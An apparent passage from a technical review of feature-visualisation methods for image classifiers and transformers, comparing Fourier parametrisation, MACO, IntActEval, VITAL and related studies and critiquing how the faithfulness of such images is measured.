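The checkerboard from the strided convolution helps explain why shifts work. At the network's strided layers, Herdt and colleagues average the gradient over four versions, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. Every pixel then receives the average of 1, 1, 1 and −1, which is 0.5, so the pattern disappears. Jitter does something similar over many steps by shifting the image itself, so that the network's grid falls on different pixels each time.

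Coarse patterns survive this averaging much better. Suppose the gradient contains one set of stripes that repeats every two pixels and another that repeats every 64. Averaging each set with a copy of itself shifted sideways by one pixel cancels the first completely and leaves 99.9 per cent of the second. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a related result for maps of pixel importance. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation in the network's output, and averaging over random perturbations dampens it. "Rapid" here describes how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not how fine the stripes in an image are.

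Random transformations change the objective as well as filtering out noise. An image that excites the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place has a low average activation across the transformed copies. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experiments, stronger transformations changed one feature's visualisation from a muddy texture to a cable-like shape, which also appeared in dataset images that activated the feature.

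Random crops and added noise lower the finished image's activation. Fel and colleagues measured this with their own method on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The class logit rose from 5.05 to 8.18 when they removed the random crops, and to 11.7 when they also removed the noise.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

Combining scaling with random transformations worked well on the networks of 2017 but less well on later ones. Fel and colleagues used the scaled Fourier recipe to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes in a vision transformer. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The derivation above suggests that this can happen because scaling only slows the growth of high frequencies, so a gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction will still build them up.

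Their alternative, MACO (short for magnitude-constrained optimisation), makes such a build-up impossible. It works in six steps.

1. Average the magnitude at each frequency over a large set of photographs, and call the result r(f). This needs doing only once.
2. Give each frequency a random phase φ(f).
3. Build the image from the coefficients r(f)e^(iφ(f)) with the inverse Fourier transform.
4. Add random noise, cut out a random crop, on average about 25 per cent of the image, and resize it.
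5. Run the crop through the network and work the gradient of the objective back to the phases.
6. Update the phases only, and return to step 3 until the search has made 256 updates.

The method also averages the pixel gradients from all the steps and uses the average as a transparency mask, which fades the parts of the picture where changes had little effect on the objective.

A phase update moves a coefficient around a circle of radius r(f), which shifts the stripes without changing their strength. The gradient with respect to the phase is proportional to r(f), and so is the distance the coefficient moves for a given change of phase. For a small step of plain gradient ascent, r(f)² therefore replaces s(f)² in the derivation. Like the scaled search, MACO moves coarse patterns faster than fine ones, but it also fixes each pattern's strength.

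The fixed magnitudes rule out a plain grey square, a lone white dot and practically every photograph, since hardly any photograph has exactly average magnitudes at every frequency. Because the magnitudes determine the norm, all the images that step 3 can build have the same norm. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the norm in 2009, but MACO fixes the strength of each frequency separately. MACO therefore cannot produce the ideal image for a unit that responds most to fine, regular stripes, because that image would put nearly all its strength into one frequency. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for instance to show that a network relies on a misleading feature.

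Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes by saying that people recognise objects by phase and not by magnitude. The psychological evidence may be more mixed, as the title of a 2004 work they cite describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude). What helps people recognise an image is relevant to its plausibility, but doesn't show whether a network depends on phase in the same way. MACO did better than the scaled Fourier recipe on Fel and colleagues' own metrics, which mostly measure likeness to natural images.

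MACO remains in use. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calls it probably the latest of the available techniques and uses it to make images that contain no information from the model's point of view. Its default settings differ between software implementations. Xplique's guide, *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, gives a default of 256 steps with 32 crops each, and the crops shrink from 50 to 5 per cent of the image size as the search proceeds. Horama's default is 1,000 steps with six crops each. Horama therefore runs nearly four times as many steps but shows the network fewer crops in total, 6,000 compared with Xplique's 8,192.

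### Intermediate layers and vision transformers

Zhu and Cangelosi applied their Fourier method to the class logits and intermediate layers of three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

A vision transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense. It cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, which it updates from layer to layer using information from all the other tokens. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one position in this list as the equivalent of a channel. If hₜₖ(x) is the k-th number in token t and there are T tokens, the objective can be written as

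a(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜₖ(x)

This corresponds to a channel's mean activation, but averaged over tokens instead of grid positions. The rest of the method stays the same because it requires only a gradient with respect to the image.

In MobileNet, the early layers produced images of edges and fine textures, the middle layers grids and honeycombs, and the later layers fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. In the transformer, the first two layers produced dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and spread across the whole image. Images for the transformer's class logits were more diffuse than those for the convolutional networks, although the red and black spots of a ladybird were still visible.

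Zhu and Cangelosi see a possible trend towards more abstract images in larger models. They used four networks, and the largest is also the only transformer, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of architecture. They describe the images without measuring them, and they do not compare the recipe with a pixel search. Earlier work had already visualised some intermediate layers. *Feature Visualization* mostly showed channels inside GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues published images for channels in four blocks of FlexiViT. Zhu and Cangelosi's main addition is to apply a single procedure across several architectures.

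The explanation of why the recipe works also has a gap. Zhu and Cangelosi write the image as the inverse transform of z, without the factor s(f), and update z by plain gradient ascent. They say this formulation "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts", but by the derivation above, it should take the same steps as a pixel search, apart from a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The smoother images may come from the recipe's random transformations, or from scaling in the code that the formula leaves out.

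The same paper uses a pixel search to fool the networks. The search starts from a photograph, raises the logit of a wrong class for 30 steps, and allows no pixel to change by more than 0.01 for ResNet50V2 or 0.05 for the transformer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A total-variation penalty keeps the changes smooth. In the published examples, the network then classifies a ladybird as a monarch butterfly, although the photograph looks almost the same to a person. For the transformer, the changes form a visible grid, which Zhu and Cangelosi tentatively attribute to the way it cuts images into patches.

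## The view that the strongest activation marks the most faithful image

Different recipes can produce very different pictures of the same part of a network. One way to choose between them is to feed each picture back into the network and trust the one that produces the highest activation. Gathers and colleagues based IntActEval, their method for ranking visualisation recipes, on this approach.

### Arguments for trusting the activation

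An image made by gradient ascent, unlike a photograph, gets its content from changes that raised the activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues therefore argue that optimisation separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely occur alongside them.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where this worked. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees, but no birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with Photoshop. The network's caption still included a bird. Natural photographs that get this caption would rarely have revealed the problem, because most contain both a bird and a branch.

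A second argument concerns regularisation, which Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls a form of "pre-interpretation" because it pushes the image towards natural pictures before anyone looks at it. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related worry about powerful image priors, which are regularisers that favour realistic pictures. A feature in such an image may come from the prior, the network or both.

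Gathers and colleagues add that human judges are slow, introduce bias and often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. They think the network's own output is a more objective measure. If an image looks like static, they conclude that the network's features are hard for people to recognise, and they don't count it against the method.

The same group had already applied this reasoning to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) warned that an explanation can look reasonable and still misrepresent what the model uses. They expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful map because it "works directly on the trained model without any further modification or changes".

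Olah and colleagues do not fully endorse this view. They warn that an unconstrained search produces adversarial examples, patterns that activate units in ways that don't occur in real life. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but gives images with less connection to real use. As regularisation gets stronger, the images become more realistic, but the correlations risk coming back.

The bird example is also hard to reconcile with a preference for unregularised images. Nguyen and colleagues made the images in that example with a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, so they are strongly regularised. Gathers and colleagues object that a generator adds layers to the original network, and that the visualisation may therefore be faithful only to the modified network. Yet the one in the bird example revealed a real cause of the captioner's behaviour, which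 was confirmed with an edited photograph rather than by the visualisation's activation.

A prior does not always override what the classifier has learned. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the images from their generator showed the swapped colours.

### Five searches on seven networks

IntActEval compares five versions of activation maximisation on AlexNet, DenseNet, EfficientNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. Gathers and colleagues took all seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. They trained one copy of each network in the standard way and another adversarially, using images altered to fool the network.

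Every search maximised the mean of all activations in the last convolutional layer. All five methods started from random noise and used the same learning rate.

| Method | Addition to plain gradient ascent | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Fresh random noise at every step, σ = 0.5 | 1 |
| Vanilla | None | 2 |
| Frequency penalisation | Slight shrinking of pixel values and two kinds of cropping at every step; a bilateral blur every third step | 3 |
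| Transformation robustness | Shifts of up to 4 pixels every 10 steps; rotations of up to 5 degrees every 20 steps | 4 |
| Combined | Both of the previous two sets | 5 |

The scoring works as follows.

1. Run the search for 250 steps and keep the image from every step.
2. Feed each image back into the network and record its activation aₜ, where t is the step number.
3. Plot the activations against the step number and calculate the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule, Σₜ (aₜ + aₜ₊₁)/2.
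4. Repeat with new random noise until there are ten runs, and average the scores.

The area is the faithfulness score. Five methods, seven architectures, two kinds of training and ten runs made 700 searches, which took an average of 7.9 seconds each.

The team had checked its choice of 250 steps on MobileNetV2, where the relative change in activation,

Δ = |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| / aₜ

had fallen below 0.001 for all five methods by then. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees convergence mathematically. They also looked at images from later steps on all the networks and saw no difference.

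Gaussian noise ranked first on five networks and vanilla ascent on the other two. These two methods scored similarly and beat the other three on every network. Frequency penalisation and transformation robustness scored almost the same overall, but their order depended on the architecture. For instance, transformation robustness scored much higher on DenseNet, and frequency penalisation on SqueezeNet. Gathers and colleagues suspect that each regulariser removes features that some networks depend on more than others. Combining these two regularisers gave the lowest scores.

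Adversarial training made no statistically significant difference to any method's score, but it made the images look more plausible, so the team recommends visualising adversarially trained networks. They prefer vanilla ascent for this because it scored about as well as Gaussian noise and left less visible noise in the image.

### Scoring a search by its own objective

The score measures the activation that the search is designed to increase. Suppose x* has the highest activation of any image, and x̂ maximises the penalised objective a(x) − λR(x). Then a(x̂) can't be greater than a(x*), whatever the penalty is. With a perfect optimiser, the unpenalised search would therefore always score at least as high as the penalised one.

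The result was not entirely predictable, because real optimisers can stop at a local maximum. Gathers and colleagues expected regularisers to help the search escape local maxima. On these networks, the noise-reducing regularisers evidently did not help enough to offset how much they reduced activation. This is a useful finding about optimisation, but it can't show that activation is the right measure of faithfulness.

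They chose this design because it tests the central claim made for any visualisation method, that the image maximally activates its target. Researchers have usually claimed more. Geirhos and colleagues collected statements from earlier papers, including several by Olah and co-authors in 2017 and 2018, that present the images as showing what a network detects or is looking for. An image could activate its target very strongly and still be a poor guide to what the network detects in ordinary photographs.

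Measuring activation strength doesn't require human judgement, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of internal processing also relies on the network's own activations and needs no human viewers, yet it measures something other than how strongly an image activates a unit.

Some researchers use "faithfulness" in nearly the opposite sense. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method that discourages artificial colours and features that might strongly activate a neuron but lie far from natural inputs. According to the paper, irrelevant features make earlier visualisations less faithful. Gathers and colleagues, by contrast, consider photographs from the dataset less faithful because they can't produce such high activations.

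Gathers and colleagues also conclude that convolutional networks probably learn to treat noise as an important feature in their decisions. Earlier research on adversarial examples makes this plausible, but the experiment measures the mean activation of one layer, not decisions. Noise could raise that mean without affecting how the network classifies photographs. A more direct test would be to remove fine detail from the CIFAR-10 test images and measure how far accuracy falls.

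Another difficulty in comparing standard and adversarial training is that the two networks' activations may not share a scale. Suppose someone doubled the output of a network's last convolutional layer and then halved it before the next operation. The network would classify every image exactly as before, but every activation that IntActEval records would double. The ranking of the five methods within one network would stay the same, but similar scores for two networks are weak evidence that their visualisations are equally faithful. The confidence intervals don't account for this difference in scale, because the ten runs vary the random noise and use the same trained network.

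### A mean over the whole layer

IntActEval maximises the mean of an entire layer, whereas researchers usually want to know about a particular unit or feature. The team chose this target because maximising the last convolutional layer gives distinctive images that combine high-level features. This may be a reasonable way to get one picture per network, but it makes the result hard to apply to single units.

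A layer's mean activation, like a channel's, does not show where the activation is. In a layer with 500 channels, raising every channel by 1 increases the mean as much as raising only five of them by 100. A researcher could not tell from either result whether the image is a good picture of channel 37.

The causal argument from *Feature Visualization* is also weaker when the objective is a layer mean. If an image optimised for a single unit contains a wheel-like shape, the shape probably helped to activate that unit, but with a layer mean it may have activated any of hundreds of channels.

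### The area favours a fast start

Gathers and colleagues use the area under the curve so that every step counts towards the score, because they think a single reading, such as the last or highest activation, can mislead. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a useful way to analyse such choices by separating the comparisons a measure makes, how it assesses each one and how it aggregates the results. The aggregation rule matters a good deal in IntActEval.

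Imagine three searches of 250 steps:

| Activation during the search | Final activation | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 1 at once and stays there | 1 | 250 |
| Rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 | 1 | 125 |
| Jumps to 0.6 at once and stays there | 0.6 | 150 |

The first two searches end with images that activate the target equally strongly, but the first gets twice the score. The third scores higher than the second even though its final image activates the target much less. The team defines the more faithful image as the one that activates the target more, so the area, which is meant to measure faithfulness, can rank a less faithful image higher.

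The steps are equally spaced, so the area is 250 times the average activation, apart from a slightly lower weight on the first and last values. It therefore contains practically the same information as a simple average, which the team says would lose information about how the search developed.

The area under the curve made more sense in the group's earlier work. In one test, Nielsen and colleagues removed more and more pixels from a photograph in the order given by an attribution map, so every point on the curve tested the same map. In IntActEval, each point tests a different image, and someone using the method would normally look only at the last one. Averaging over all the steps protects against an unusually high or low reading at the final step, but averaging the last ten would do that too.

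The stopping rule raises similar doubts, because an activation that rises by 0.1 per cent at each step grows by 28 per cent over another 250 steps. A change just below the limit would therefore not show that the search had finished. The test is also easy to pass on MobileNetV2, whose standard design caps most activations at 6 and so eventually forces the curve to level off. The activation functions in the other six architectures have no upper limit. A longer search might therefore change the ranking found after 250 steps, and Gathers and colleagues note that the number of iterations affects the results.

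### Noise that may accumulate

The most puzzling result is that adding random noise beat plain ascent on five networks. Gathers and colleagues explain that noise lets the search explore more widely and avoid local maxima. The published equation suggests a simpler possibility:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∂a/∂xₜ + N(0, σ)

where the last term is the fresh noise, with σ = 0.5.

Each step adds independent noise, which partly cancels, so the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.5√n after n steps. After 250 steps, this is about 7.9, while pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, or from roughly −2 to 3 after the usual rescaling. The paper calls σ a variance in one place. If 0.5 is the variance, the standard deviation after 250 steps would be about 11.2.

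An image could get a high activation just because its pixel values are large. In a network made only of weighted sums and functions that turn negative values into zero, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation. Real networks also add constants, but these matter less as the pixel values grow. If the starting noise gives a positive activation, noise with 16 times the spread could give roughly 16 times the activation without showing anything new about the network.

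Gathers and colleagues say they normalised the perturbation at each step to keep its mean and variance the same, so that no method would benefit from making larger changes. However, neither their equations nor their pseudocode includes a normalisation step, and neither clips or rescales the image. Either the published description leaves something out or the noise builds up. Even normalising each perturbation would not limit the size of the final image, because 250 changes of equal size can still add up.

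IntActEval has no control that adds the noise for 250 steps without the gradient and measures the resulting activation. Such a control would help. Nielsen and colleagues included a similar baseline in their tests of attribution maps, using random noise in place of a map.

The noise also had a different role in the method Gathers and colleagues took it from. Nguyen and colleagues describe that method as a search with three parts: a push towards the target class, a pull towards realistic images and a small amount of noise for variety. The version in IntActEval keeps the noise but omits the pull, which limits how much the noise can build up. If, for example, the pull shrank the image by 10 per cent at each step and the search then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread from the noise would level off at about 1.15, however long the search ran.

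The experiment's version of transformation robustness also differs from the one in *Feature Visualization*, which transforms the image at every step. IntActEval transforms it only occasionally and then continues from the altered image. Gathers and colleagues explain that the transformations lower the activation and that the search needs time to recover. Most steps therefore maximise the activation without first transforming the image, so this method's low rank does not show how the 2017 version would have performed.

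### Objectives and parametrisations left out

IntActEval did not test direction vectors, and doing so could change the ranking. In the simplified network without constants, doubling the image's pixel values does not change its cosine similarity with a direction, so large pixel values would bring no advantage. Plain ascent might still score highest, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that unregularised ascent often produces artefacts resembling adversarial examples. But it would have to change the pattern in the image, because making the same pattern stronger would not raise the score.

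The experiment also left out the Fourier parametrisation. In the earlier two-coefficient example, the pixel search has practically reached the maximum of 0 after 250 steps, while the scaled Fourier search is still at about −0.41. The pixel search would therefore score as more faithful on IntActEval, although both searches eventually reach the same image.

Gathers and colleagues plan to extend the method to vision transformers, learned priors and photographs from the dataset. They limit their recommendation to the models they tested and to their data, which were small images in ten classes.

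### An image that outdoes a photograph of a face

Activation strength can be a poor guide to how interpretable an image is, as a study of a different kind of network shows. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied activation maximisation to seven visual regions in TRIBE v2, a brain encoder that predicts how strongly regions of the human brain will respond to a picture or video. TRIBE v2 makes its predictions from the internal features of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video.

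One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Bladon and Bent maximised

mean predicted response in the target − mean predicted response elsewhere − 0.001‖S‖²

where S is the image's set of Fourier coefficients. The middle term discourages images that excite the whole cortex. They used greyscale images with a grid of 64 by 64 frequencies and ran each search for 3,000 steps from five random starts.

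They avoided learned priors for much the same reason that Gathers and colleagues give. If a generator trained on photographs produces a face, the face may come from the generator and reveal little about the encoder. Their search used no learned prior, and all five images for the face area contained features such as eyes, noses or mouths.

The optimised image reached a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area. A photograph of a face reached 0.080, a line drawing 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The optimised image is more than four times as good as the photograph when judged by activation.

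Bladon and Bent interpret the result more cautiously. They describe the image as an adversarial super-stimulus and say that the model does not treat it as a face "in any everyday sense". They tested only one photograph and one drawing, to give a rough idea of scale, and another portrait might have scored much higher. The numbers are also a model's predictions, and nobody viewed the images in a brain scanner.

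A colour version of the search reached 0.343, which is 0.004 higher than the greyscale version. Bladon and Bent still preferred the greyscale image, because the colour search had used colour to add fine texture that raised the response without making the picture more face-like. They call the lower greyscale number "a more faithful measure" of the response to facial features. The difference is too small to be strong evidence, but their reasoning contradicts the rule that more activation means more faithfulness.

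Another comparison in their results is harder to reconcile with that rule. V1 and V2 are neighbouring regions in the early visual system. The image optimised for V1 produced a predicted response of 0.155 in V1, and the image optimised for V2 produced 0.158 there. Judged by activation alone, the V2 image would be the more faithful picture of V1. The gap is tiny, and may be partly because the objective also penalises responses in other regions. Even so, a high activation does not guarantee that an image shows anything distinctive about its target.

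Within the face area, the most recognisable face did not clearly have the highest activation either. Bladon and Bent recommend running several searches and choosing a representative image by eye. In their main figure, they replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced.

This brings back the human judgement that IntActEval is meant to remove. That judgement is easier to defend for the face area, where decades of neuroscience suggest what a good image should contain. The images for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, showed only parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent chose not to interpret them as scenes. For most units in an image classifier, researchers have no such independent evidence to guide the choice.

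## The view that a faithful image must be processed like natural images

Bladon and Bent's doubts about their face image reflect a stricter standard than whether an image activates the unit. Under this standard, a visualisation meant to explain how a network handles the images people give it, such as photographs or medical scans, must activate the unit through the same internal processing as those images.

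Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. An image that scores highly by activating other units, like the imagined dog image described earlier, shows something the network can do, but not how it processes photographs.

They had already built a network in which photographs and synthetic images reach the same unit by separate routes. They then checked whether something similar happens in an unaltered network.

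### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested InceptionV1 using images made with the 2017 recipe in *Feature Visualization*. They chose units in the last layer because each stands for a known class.

1. Make a visualisation for a class.
2. Run it through the network, along with photographs, and record the activations in every layer.
3. For any two images, rank a layer's activations from weakest to strongest and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation).
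4. Do this for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class.
5. Rescale the results and average them over the classes.

If the three similarities are s_same, s_diff and s_vis, the rescaled score for a layer is

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Suppose that, in some layer, two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.60, a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane have a correlation of 0.40, and a photograph of a cat and the "cat" visualisation have a correlation of 0.42. The score is then (0.42 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40), or 0.1.

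The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the "cat" visualisation as to a photograph of a flower or a pizza. The scores rose in the last third, where some rise is to be expected because the search maximises a unit that takes its input from those layers. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations late in the network do not prove that it processed the visualisation and the photograph along the same path.

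People who hold this view would accept a visualisation with unusual edges or fine textures. But the network also processes visualisations differently from natural images in layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts, where a picture of a cat ought to be processed like other pictures of cats.

Using ranks has the advantage of not penalising an image for strong activations alone. A visualisation that activates every unit ten times as strongly as a photograph would get a perfect rank correlation, because the order of the units is the same. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation led to the same conclusion.

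The scores may not be very precise in the earliest layers. Images of two cats may be hardly more alike there than images of a cat and an aeroplane, and the formula then divides by a small number.

A low score can also have more than one cause. The visualisation may contain patterns that never occur in photographs, or it may contain ordinary noses and eyes, but thirty of each, which would change the ranking of the units even if each nose activated the "nose" units normally. The comparison does not distinguish these cases, and the second seems less damaging.

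The result covers one recipe, one network and the units of one layer. Geirhos and colleagues propose that other researchers use the comparison as a sanity check on new methods. Failing it is evidence against a method, but passing would not prove the method trustworthy. They recommend that, until methods pass, researchers use visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset.

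### A recipe said to pass

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) reply in their NeurIPS workshop paper, *Prototype Generation*, that feature visualisation can produce natural activation paths. They support this claim by measuring how similar the internal activations of their images, called prototypes, are to those of natural images.

The recipe is fairly conventional. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a report on a contest to find hidden triggers in an image classifier, it maximises a class logit by adjusting the pixels directly. It lightly penalises high frequencies, applies random affine transformations (such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale) and rewards variety among the images.

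The two findings are compatible because they concern different recipes. If Tagade and Rumbelow are right, the failure on InceptionV1 reflects the 2017 recipe, not activation maximisation in general, and a search over pixels can produce images that the network processes like natural ones.

How much their result shows depends on the baselines. A correlation of 0.6 between a prototype and a photograph would be impressive if photographs of the same class also correlated at 0.6 and photographs of different classes at 0.2, but it would mean very little if photographs of different classes correlated at 0.58. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run both recipes on the same networks and plot the results against the same-class and different-class baselines.

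### MACO's scores

Fel and colleagues designed MACO to keep visualisations close to natural images by fixing the strength of every frequency at its average across such images. They compared it with the Fourier recipe of 2017 and with a pixel search, both using the same ten kinds of random transformation. They tested the methods on FlexiViT, ViT and ResNetV2. Each method made one image for each of 500 ImageNet classes, and they evaluated the results with three scores.

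The plausibility score measures how far an image is, inside the network, from photographs of the class. Unlike the path comparison, it has no baseline for how far apart two photographs of the class would be.

FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares whole sets of images. It summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its activations in a separate network, Inception v3, and calculates

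‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Because the activations come from Inception v3, FID shows whether the images look natural to that network, and says little about how the network under study processes them.

Transferability is the percentage of visualisations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six classifiers and reported this score for MACO and the Fourier recipe only. The table gives the average of the six.

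| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transferability, % (higher is better) | MACO | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| | Fourier | 40 | 40 | 38 |

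MACO did best on every score, although its lead on FID is small. However, transferability is an odd measure of faithfulness to one network, because transfer scores are higher for images of what classifiers have in common. If a classifier relied on a quirk that no other network shares, an accurate picture of the quirk would transfer badly.

Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one at a time on FlexiViT. Removing the random crops and the added noise raised the class logit but made the images less like natural ones, with the plausibility score worsening from 618 to 707 and FID from 208 to 325. Removing the transformations from the Fourier recipe produced the same trade-off.

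Judging by the same figures, fixing the magnitudes alone seems to have achieved little. With all random transformations removed, MACO scored 707 on plausibility against 736 for the Fourier recipe, and was slightly worse on FID, at 325 against 313. It had a clear advantage only when the crops and noise were included. With them, it beat the full Fourier recipe on likeness to natural images and also reached a higher logit, 5.05 against 3.22, so a more natural image need not always activate its target less.

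The last test measured how well visualisations helped people predict a unit's activation. Fel and colleagues showed 174 online participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. One group also saw visualisations of the unit from the Fourier recipe, two groups saw MACO images (with and without the transparency mask), and a control group saw no visualisations. The units came from the output layers of VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT.

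Participants shown MACO images chose the correct answer significantly more often than those shown Fourier images. Fourier images did not significantly improve performance compared with no visualisations, and the transparency mask made no significant difference. ViT was harder to predict than the other two networks. The experiment is better evidence for MACO than the three scores are, because neither recipe optimises its images for the task. But it concerns output units, which correspond to classes with familiar names, so a participant who recognises a shark in the visualisation, for example, can answer by looking for a shark.

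### VITAL: matching activations instead of maximising them

MACO constrains the image but still maximises a unit's activation. *VITAL* instead adjusts the image until its activations inside the network are distributed like those of real reference images. To visualise a class, it uses randomly chosen photographs of that class as references. For a unit in a middle layer, it uses the crops of training photographs that activate the unit most.

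The matching works on one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has only three positions, and the image being optimised gives them activations of 5, 1 and 3, while a reference photograph gives 2, 8 and 4. The method pairs the values by rank: the highest with the highest, the middle with the middle and the lowest with the lowest. The targets for the three positions are therefore 8, 2 and 4. The loss is the mean squared difference,

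((5 − 8)² + (1 − 2)² + (3 − 4)²) / 3 ≈ 3.7

If there are several references, the method first averages their sorted values. It sums the loss over all channels in a few selected layers, adds small penalties for noise and extreme pixel values, and changes the image to reduce the total.

Pairing by rank compares how many positions have a high activation, regardless of where they are in the picture, so a dog may stand on the left or the right. If photographs of dogs typically activate a "nose" channel strongly at two positions, an image with thirty noses gets a large loss. This penalises the repetition that may have contributed to the low scores on InceptionV1.

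Matching can copy irrelevant features when the target is a unit in the middle of a network. For example, a unit for birds' beaks may respond most to photographs that also contain grass, and copying all the activations would copy the grass. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the unit's activation backwards among earlier units according to how much each contributed. A grass channel with an activation of 9 and a relevance of 0 would have a weighted value of 0, while a beak channel with an activation of 4 and a relevance of 0.5 would have a weighted value of 2.

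The team then tested whether the network assigns images made for a class to that class. They also gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that scores how well pictures match captions. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications.

| Network | Own network: MACO | Own network: Fourier | Own network: VITAL | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 21.3 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
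| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 60.1 | over 99.9 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 17.0 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

On four of the five networks, most of the images that MACO and the Fourier recipe made for a class were classified as a different class. *VITAL* attributes this to irrelevant features that mislead the network. The objective may also contribute, since both recipes maximise a logit and so ignore the other classes. Whatever the cause, such an image does not show what makes the network choose the intended class.

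MACO's figures here are hard to reconcile with its earlier transferability scores. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers each assigned between 82 and 97 per cent of the images made for ResNetV2 to the intended class, whereas in the later paper ResNet50 did so for only 29 per cent of the images made for it. The two studies used different networks, and Fel and colleagues made their images at 512 pixels across, compared with 224 in the later paper. If details like these explain the gap, both sets of figures depend on them as well as on the method.

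Images that a network assigns to the intended class are not necessarily natural either. DeepInversion, an older method, combines a class score with statistics of the network's features. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 correctly classified 100 per cent of the images it generated for them, but CLIP recognised 30 per cent of those made for ResNet50 and 10 per cent of those made for DenseNet121.

The team also mapped the activations just before the output for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters, VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct clusters, and the Fourier images all fell at about the same point, away from the photographs. Visualisations and photographs had been more alike in InceptionV1's late layers, so the Fourier method's results may depend on the network. However, the map reduces many dimensions to two, so distances on it are only approximate.

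Finally, 58 participants judged the images in three ways:

- They rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched the name of its class.
- They rated how well an image for a middle-layer unit matched real crops that excite the unit.
- They described an image in their own words, and a language model compared the description with the class name.

VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, its median similarity to the correct name was more than 0.2 higher. The differences are large, but all three tasks measure plausibility, and none required participants to predict what the network would do. The second task also especially suits VITAL, because the method builds its images to share the internal statistics of such crops.

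### The least unnatural images that excite a feature

Zhou and colleagues look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single picture, and ask that it should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images while reaching a required average activation. "Close" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and q(x) its probability in the new distribution. The sum runs over all images, and the divergence is zero only if q and p are the same.

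This problem has an exact solution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

Here s(x) is the feature's activation, and β is a number that rises with the required average. The formula multiplies each image's natural probability by a factor that grows with the image's activation. When β is 0, the result is the distribution of natural images. As β grows without limit, only the images with the highest activation remain, and these are the images that activation maximisation is meant to find.

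To see how this differs from picking the top images in a dataset, suppose 90 per cent of natural images give a feature an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 5 and 1 per cent give 10. Both rules below produce an average activation of 5.5.

| Rule | Share at 0 | Share at 5 | Share at 10 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
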